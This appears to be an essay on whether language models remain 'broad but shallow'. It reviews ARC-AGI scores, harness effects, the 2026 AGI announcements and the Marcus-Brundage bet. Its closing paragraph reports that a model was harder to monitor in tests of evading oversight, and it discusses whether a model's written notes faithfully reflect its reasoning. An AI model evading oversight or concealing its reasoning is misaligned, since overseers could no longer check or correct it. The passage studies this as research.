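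The table has no row for depth as understanding, because this kind of depth concerns how a system produces its answers. It could still explain the differences between rows, because a system with a working model of its subject should lose less of its breadth when the tasks become unfamiliar.

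## The ARC-AGI tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks, 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles tasks it has never seen, so they come closer than most benchmarks to measuring depth as transfer. Chollet published the first one in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as the efficient acquisition of skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he later set up with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and has added two harder ones.

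A puzzle in the first test consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the others. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its latest test.

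The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that an object persists while it moves or the difference between inside and outside. They contain no words, and facts about the world don't help. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't succeed by memorising earlier answers. A few pairs of grids are also too little data for ordinary training.

If ordinary people can solve such puzzles without practice and a machine can't, the machine lacks an ability that people have, which is evidence that it isn't an AGI. Success proves much less, because a machine may succeed in a way that is useless for anything else. Two programs that couldn't hold a conversation or plan a holiday have solved some of the puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 percent of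 a set of puzzles from the first test. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that scores 13.33 percent on public puzzles from the second.

### Two sets of puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for AI for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by trying out combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says their scores rose from zero with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, although developers had made the models far larger.

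In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that OpenAI had trained the model on the public training puzzles. Even the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, according to Willison (2024) in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different version of o3, which scored 41 percent at its low setting.

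Both sides of the scaling debate can cite this result. Larger models and more training text had not been enough to solve these puzzles, but o3 was still a language model.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer, and they take people minutes to solve. Before the test's release, Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported a forecast that o3 might score under 30 percent on it. The released version of o3 scored about 3 percent.

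The 2025 contest on this test attracted 1,455 teams, whose systems had to run on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system solved 24 percent of the private puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. Commercial models scored higher but cost more. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, run in a special harness, had reached 54 percent at about $30. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent.

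The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists the human score as 100 percent because at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on LessWrong, uses the foundation's data to estimate that the average tester solved at most 53 percent of the puzzles used to rank models. By that estimate, the best systems had roughly caught up with the average tester by the end of 2025, though their scores were only about half the human score on the leaderboard. The post also predicted that no system would ever exceed 95 percent, but GPT-6.2 did in November 2026.

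By then the puzzles had probably become more familiar to the models. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the test or any colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on its successful reasoning. The model may then need only what Chollet calls local generalisation to solve a "new" puzzle.

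### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, depending on the game. The only instructions are that this is a game and the goal is to win. The player has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win.

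The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. This test is a practical version of the complexity measure in Chollet's formula.

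A system's score on each level it completes is

S = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of moves the system made and h is the number that the median player made, among the people who completed that level. A system that needs twice as many moves as the median player gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A cap stops a very short solution from earning much more than 100 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, for example, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that equals the median player on the first three and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent. Only moves count. A system can think for as long as it likes between them.

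To measure human performance, the foundation recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco and gave them games they had never seen. It says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, again meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, so a perfect score is well above what an average person would get.

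The leading models at first scored below 1 percent, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4 percent and GPT-5.4 at 0.2 percent. In a preview contest the year before, 12.58 percent on three hidden games had gone to a small image-processing network that learned which moves changed the screen and otherwise searched more or less at random. In April ARC Prize wrote of its human data, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1 percent in May. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent.

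### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. It found much of the explanation in the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from July, describes what happened at each move:

1. The official harness showed the model the current screen and a record of its earlier moves, with brief notes.
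2. The model reasoned in private and replied with a move.
3. The harness made the move and deleted the private reasoning.
4. Once the whole record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

Suppose the model works out at move 12 that touching a blue square opens a door. At move 13 it can see that it touched the square, but unless it wrote down the reason, it has to work out the rule again.

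OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarised the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the same games.

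The foundation used a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and an elaborate harness can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. In one early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from zero to 97.1 percent and left it at zero on another. The foundation took such results as evidence that specially built harnesses don't transfer to new games. This example only partly supports that conclusion, because the Duke group had developed its harness on three other games and hadn't prepared for the one where it scored 97.1 percent.

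Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's private reasoning and used compaction.

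| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. If "none" means that the model produced no private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so the 61-point gap in the bottom row must come mainly from a better record of the game.

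The standard score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same simple interface. TNW criticizes many reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still far above Sol's score. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and a system that can't decide what to write down does lack a useful ability.

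The adapter score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on notes. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and we would attribute this to amnesia, not a lack of intelligence. The adapter uses general features that OpenAI offers to any developer, and contains no advice about the games. It also made the test cheaper, at $18,817 for the best run compared with $26,098. Its main disadvantage is that outsiders can't read the reasoning it preserves, so they can't check how the model reached its moves.

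### The scores of November and December

Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers the foundation's announcement of December 4, give these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best score | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
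| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model can use its maker's own features, and Fable 5.2 leads when all the models use the same features.

Weaker models' scores show how different the two tests are. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 61.4 and 10.05 percent on the same tests. A model that can find the rule behind a finished set of examples evidently can't always discover a game's rules by exploring it. Another possible explanation is that developers had trained these models on many grid puzzles and few games.

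In the 2026 contest, where systems had to run offline, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 percent, compared with 24 percent the previous year. A team from Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agent runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder designed much of this procedure for these games, so the score reflects his understanding of the test as well as the model's abilities.

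### Learning with fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median among players who completed the level on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency, because even an AI that could finish a game would probably need many more moves to explore it. This was a reasonable guess, since language models had read far more than any person and still failed at simple things.

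ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing. Systems that search by brute force still waste moves, but once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

Astra's notes suggest that it does this with a working model of the game. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test, where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. GPT-3.5, which needlessly brought the goat back across the river, had nothing comparable. Astra's notes and programs are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only produce text that resembles earlier text.

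The count of moves still has limits as a comparison between Astra and people. Astra could reason at length before each move without lowering its score, whereas people had about 20 minutes per game. The testers also earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so many of them may have pressed keys just to see what happened. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that similar efficiency doesn't show that a person and a model formed the same ideas or revised them in the same way. This limitation matters less for a definition of AGI based on what a system can learn to do than for a theory of the mind.

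### Small worlds, and what they cost

The foundation doesn't think the score shows that Astra is an AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", and the foundation says it made clear at the launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games test only a small part of that ability. They are deterministic, meaning the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Each game has a fixed goal, and nothing happens until the player moves. A new employee, by contrast, can't take back a sent email and has to learn from colleagues who contradict one another, in a job whose goals may change.

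"As efficiently" also depends on what one counts. The foundation uses moves as a stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. Measured in money, Astra is much less efficient than people. If its best run covered the 55 games of the set once, it cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. At the 42 percent success rate on the public games, this comes to about $35 per finished game, or about a tenth of Astra's cost. The private games are harder for people, so the true gap is probably smaller. The foundation also estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, but this isn't comparable with Astra's price, which covers much more than electricity.

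Such gaps can close quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 already matched the average human tester at a cost of $1.90 per puzzle, while the testers received $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus a fee for attending.

It is harder to tell whether developers trained their models for games like these. The foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones, which rules out simple memorisation. But a company could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and train a model to explore them. The foundation tries to discount scores that come from such preparation, though it can't inspect what a company used in training.

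Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Astra's progress was narrow. TNW reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced, despite its huge gain on ARC-AGI-3. But with a harness from Nvidia, the older Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to completing every level, which suggests that a model could already have most of the necessary ability without further training, though it isn't clear how much the harness contributed. Neither result is conclusive. By Chollet's own definition, how intelligent the score shows Astra to be depends heavily on whether its progress was narrow.

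A new kind of test would help, because models' first scores on it would come before anyone could prepare for it. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. This may weaken the reasoning behind the series, which was that failure counted against AGI because ordinary people could pass the tests without training. If the new tasks require more inventiveness than most people have, a machine could fail them and still be as generally intelligent as we are.

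## The AGI announcements of September 2026 and the replies to them

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

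Some of Brockman's other remarks were more cautious. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was more direct in an interview that the AGI Society quotes, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

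Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently described AGI on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". The Huxiu essay counts three different answers from OpenAI's executives about their progress: AGI before the end of the year, 80 percent of the way there, and Brockman's. It treats the wider disagreement as proof that AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. Irving's comparison with London is a good reply, since people driving there are most likely to disagree about whether they have arrived when they are already in the suburbs.

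On September 6 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to Astra and that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI's official account hadn't used the term, and that Huang, who didn't build Astra, left out Brockman's hedges about it.

Neither man named a test for AGI. Huang had offered one in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention it. In August, Huang had told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. AGI "for certain tasks" is hard to distinguish from narrow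 AI.

Both men also had products to sell. OpenAI sells access to Astra, and Huang wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 due to come online soon. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false.

Investors were not obviously persuaded. Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the next trading day. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide and real interest rates (rates after inflation) a better one. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and companies want to borrow more, so rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra growth. Growth of 10 percent would imply real rates near 10 percent, and actual rates were far lower. This is some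 evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth. But investors could be wrong, and a machine could be generally intelligent without making the economy grow that fast.

### Astra and the tests since Turing

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which organises the field's annual conference, compared Astra's public results with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. These include Turing's test, the coffee test, the robot student test, Nilsson's employment test and some less familiar ones. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine has to solve any problem an examiner can construct from the objects in a room. In the Lovelace Test, it has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. The test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

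For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society cited evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra's results came mainly from ARC-AGI-3 and from benchmarks that OpenAI had reported, in areas such as mathematics, programming and computer use. Some gaps were unavoidable, because a degree takes years and Astra had been out for a week, and because the coffee test requires a robot body.

Missing evidence doesn't show that a system failed a test, and some of these tests would settle little even if someone ran them. The Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers can't explain, is a poor fit for neural networks. Nobody can trace how a large network produces most of its answers, so even a mediocre poem would pass if the designers had to explain it fully. If "we trained it on a lot of poetry" counts as an explanation, no language model could ever pass.

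The society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra only converted it into a form that a computer can check, and verified it.

This rule is right for judging Huang's claim, which was about one model. A hospital can treat almost any disease, but no single doctor in it can. The rule matters less for the claim that language models in general are broad but shallow, which needs qualifying if any language model has depth, even an unreleased one.

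### Objections to the announcements

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". This is a fair description of Huang's post. Brockman had at least cited Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score and its ability to operate a computer as evidence, though he didn't explain why these would be enough.

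Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He said he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is close to Chollet's criterion of early 2025, that AGI will have arrived when such problems are no longer easy to find. Walsh gave no example, but his prediction is easy to test, and a single failure would confirm it. Showing that Astra isn't generally intelligent would take many related failures, since adults also fail at some things that eight-year-olds do well.

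Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions. What counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so the term reflects a value judgment. "Generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason not to accept Brockman's claim, but it is equally a reason not to assert that Astra hasn't achieved AGI.

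The consultancy Forrester had already published its criteria in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. It concluded that Astra had reached the first of four stages, "competent" AGI. However, that stage requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system that does no more than this is neither autonomous nor general, so it doesn't meet Forrester's definition of AGI.

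Goertzel, one of the field's founders, told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing for him that he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is an odd argument against calling Astra an AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at least as generally intelligent as he is. He presumably meant only the tasks he had given it, and he may be right that none of them produced a surprising idea.

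Bach expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a human, to have read far less, and still to learn and reason much better. No human meets this standard. It describes a superintelligence, or at least a much more elegant machine than anyone has built. It is true that language models need far more text than people do, and this counts against them under any definition that considers how much training a system needs.

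### The Marcus-Brundage bet

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI when they made it. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on December 30, 2024. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and its characters' motives.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
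3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
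9. Make scientific discoveries that change a field and deserve a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The system must do tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary bet at these odds, Brundage would need a chance of winning above about 91 percent to expect a profit.

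A panel of judges will decide the bet. Developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as the cooking in Marcus's earlier offer to Musk, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, as *2025 in AI predictions* records. On the day of Astra's launch he wrote, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that as far as he knew no AI had yet done any of them.

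Within days, Astra did something close to the tenth task when it put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer can check. But that was one proof, and the bet requires a system to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure. A system with a 98 percent chance of converting each paper would convert all 20 only about two-thirds of the time.

The fourth task may also be within reach, since the leading models can now finish nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games are very small, and "almost any new video game" includes large ones that require quick reactions.

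A reader who commented on the bet objected that tasks 7, 8 and 9 verge on superintelligence, because very few people could do any of them. Forrester makes a similar complaint. Their objection has force because a win requires eight of the ten tasks, so AI has to do at least one of these three. Brundage would still lose if AI could do everything a competent lawyer, programmer and film critic can do, and also convert any proof, but could do none of the three.

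Marcus and Brundage acknowledge that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans. They agreed only that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. This is reasonable, but a system that does fewer than eight could still be general, so the bet is a poor standard for rejecting Huang's claim. The first four tasks, which Marcus and Brundage would expect of ordinary adults, would make a better one. If Astra really can't follow a film, that counts against the claim much more than being unable to write one.

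### Skill

The evidence of late 2026 is relevant to each meaning of "deep", though the announcements don't settle whether language models are still "broad but shallow". If "deep" refers to skill, mathematics is the clearest case against calling the models shallow.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the strongest example. Engineers use the equations to predict how air flows over a wing, but mathematicians hadn't been able to rule out that a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Motion can pass from large swirls to smaller and smaller ones, and the known methods can't bound what happens at the smallest scales. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

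*2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The forecast was about eight months too early. The proof came after an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in August 2026.

Marcus's phrase "masters of none" is therefore no longer true of language models in mathematics. A different model found the Navier–Stokes proof, but Astra is also very good at mathematics. It scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and Axios reports that it helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Unlike Deep Blue, Astra can draft a tax return and lay out a circuit board.

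The evidence of skill is weaker in domains where a program can't check the work. A model can attempt a proof many times and learn from a program that checks which attempts are valid, but no program can judge whether a novel is dull. Marcus expected Astra to do best in domains where answers can be verified, and the results so far mostly fit his prediction.

### Reliability

Astra's scores varied a great deal between kinds of work. The AGI Society lists these among the results that OpenAI reported:

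| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work with typed computer commands | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra matches or outperforms people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails when the work is long and its goals are vague. This is plausible and fits the Remote Labor Index, where even the best model in November failed at more than half of the projects.

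But these scores can't separate unreliability from missing skills. That would take repeated attempts at each task, like those METR used with GPT-5.

An agent can also score low on long tasks while making few mistakes. If a workflow has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95.7 percent of the time will finish only about 41 percent of workflows. A mathematical proof has many steps too, but a model can go back and repair it before anyone sees it, which an agent can't do after sending a customer the wrong invoice.

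As an example, Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests too readily, and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. One case proves little, since many new shops lose money, but this one fell far short of the billion-dollar company in Huang's March definition.

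Marcus still considered reliability a weakness in November. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) cites studies in which companies got little return on their spending on AI. He grants that there is a case that things are improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors are spending. Even if he is right, poor returns are better evidence about the business than about the models' intelligence, because a system could be as reliable as an employee and still cost too much to be a good investment.

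### Transfer, and learning that lasts

Quattrociocchi and colleagues complained early in 2026 that people who announce AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The Navier–Stokes proof is a partial answer, because nobody had solved the problem before and so the solution couldn't have been in the training data. But the methods may have been, and moving from known theorems to unknown ones is a smaller step than moving from mathematics to running a shop. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence of transfer, since it had to discover the rules of each game by playing it.

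Astra doesn't retain what it learns in this way. Huxiu points out that Astra discards the notation it invents for a game and can't build on it in the next task. Forrester describes this as learning that "dies with the run". The games reward a system for learning quickly, but not for remembering what it learned.

This matters for most jobs. Suppose a new office assistant makes 20 mistakes in the first week and 10 percent fewer in each week after that, while an AI agent makes eight mistakes every week and never improves. The agent is far better at first, and a benchmark that lasts an afternoon would show only that advantage. But from the tenth week on, the assistant makes fewer mistakes than the agent, and over half a year the assistant makes about 187 in total, compared with the agent's 208.

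Developers have several ways to make a model's learning last, but each has difficulties. The harness can save notes and show them to the model later. This works well for facts, such as a client's address, but less well for skills, which are hard to learn from written notes. The company can also train a new version, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, but a new version doesn't usually learn how one office likes its reports.

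The most direct way to let a model keep learning would be to let its connection strengths keep changing while people use it. But the same connections store old and new skills, so new training can damage what the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If many users shared the changing model, something it learned from one user could come out in a conversation with another. The developer also could no longer be sure that the model people were using was the one it had tested for safety.

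Whether this gap rules out AGI depends on the definition. Henry Molaison had much the same gap after his operation, but few people would say he had stopped being generally intelligent. Like a language model, he relied on what he had learned before. But he couldn't have held most jobs. A model with the same gap might count as generally intelligent in its reasoning and still fail an economic definition. It would also fail Goertzel's robot student test, unless its notes were good enough to get it through several years of courses.

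### Understanding

Marcus's reply to Astra's release was partly approving. In the *Hot take*, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and uses symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He was referring to Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which in one case recorded which way a central hub was pointing and the lengths of the attached mechanisms.

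In 2022 Marcus saw no reason to think that language models had acquired "cognitive models of the world", and he took their simple mistakes as signs that they lacked them. He now accepts that Astra can build such models to some extent, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. Researchers can answer that question by testing how reliable the ability is and how well it transfers. His concession weakens his prediction that more training would not supply understanding, unless Astra's developers gave it this ability by some other means. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

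The proofs also count as evidence of understanding. The usual worry is that a system reaches the right answer for the wrong reason, as the skin-cancer network did with its rulers, but a proof is correct only if its reasoning is valid. Wang and Ji's student who can only repeat that the answer is A could not have written the Navier–Stokes proof or put it into a form that a computer can check. A sceptic can reply that a system might produce valid steps without understanding what they are about, but it is hard to name a further test of mathematical understanding that a human mathematician would pass and the model would fail.

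Written notes, however, are good evidence only if the model relies on them. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company added that Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require, which makes it more likely that its notes on a difficult game are genuine. One way to check would be to change a rule halfway through a game without warning. A player with a working model of the game should notice that its predictions are failing, then find and correct the wrong entry, whereas one that was only imitating good notes would probably keep writing them without correcting the error.
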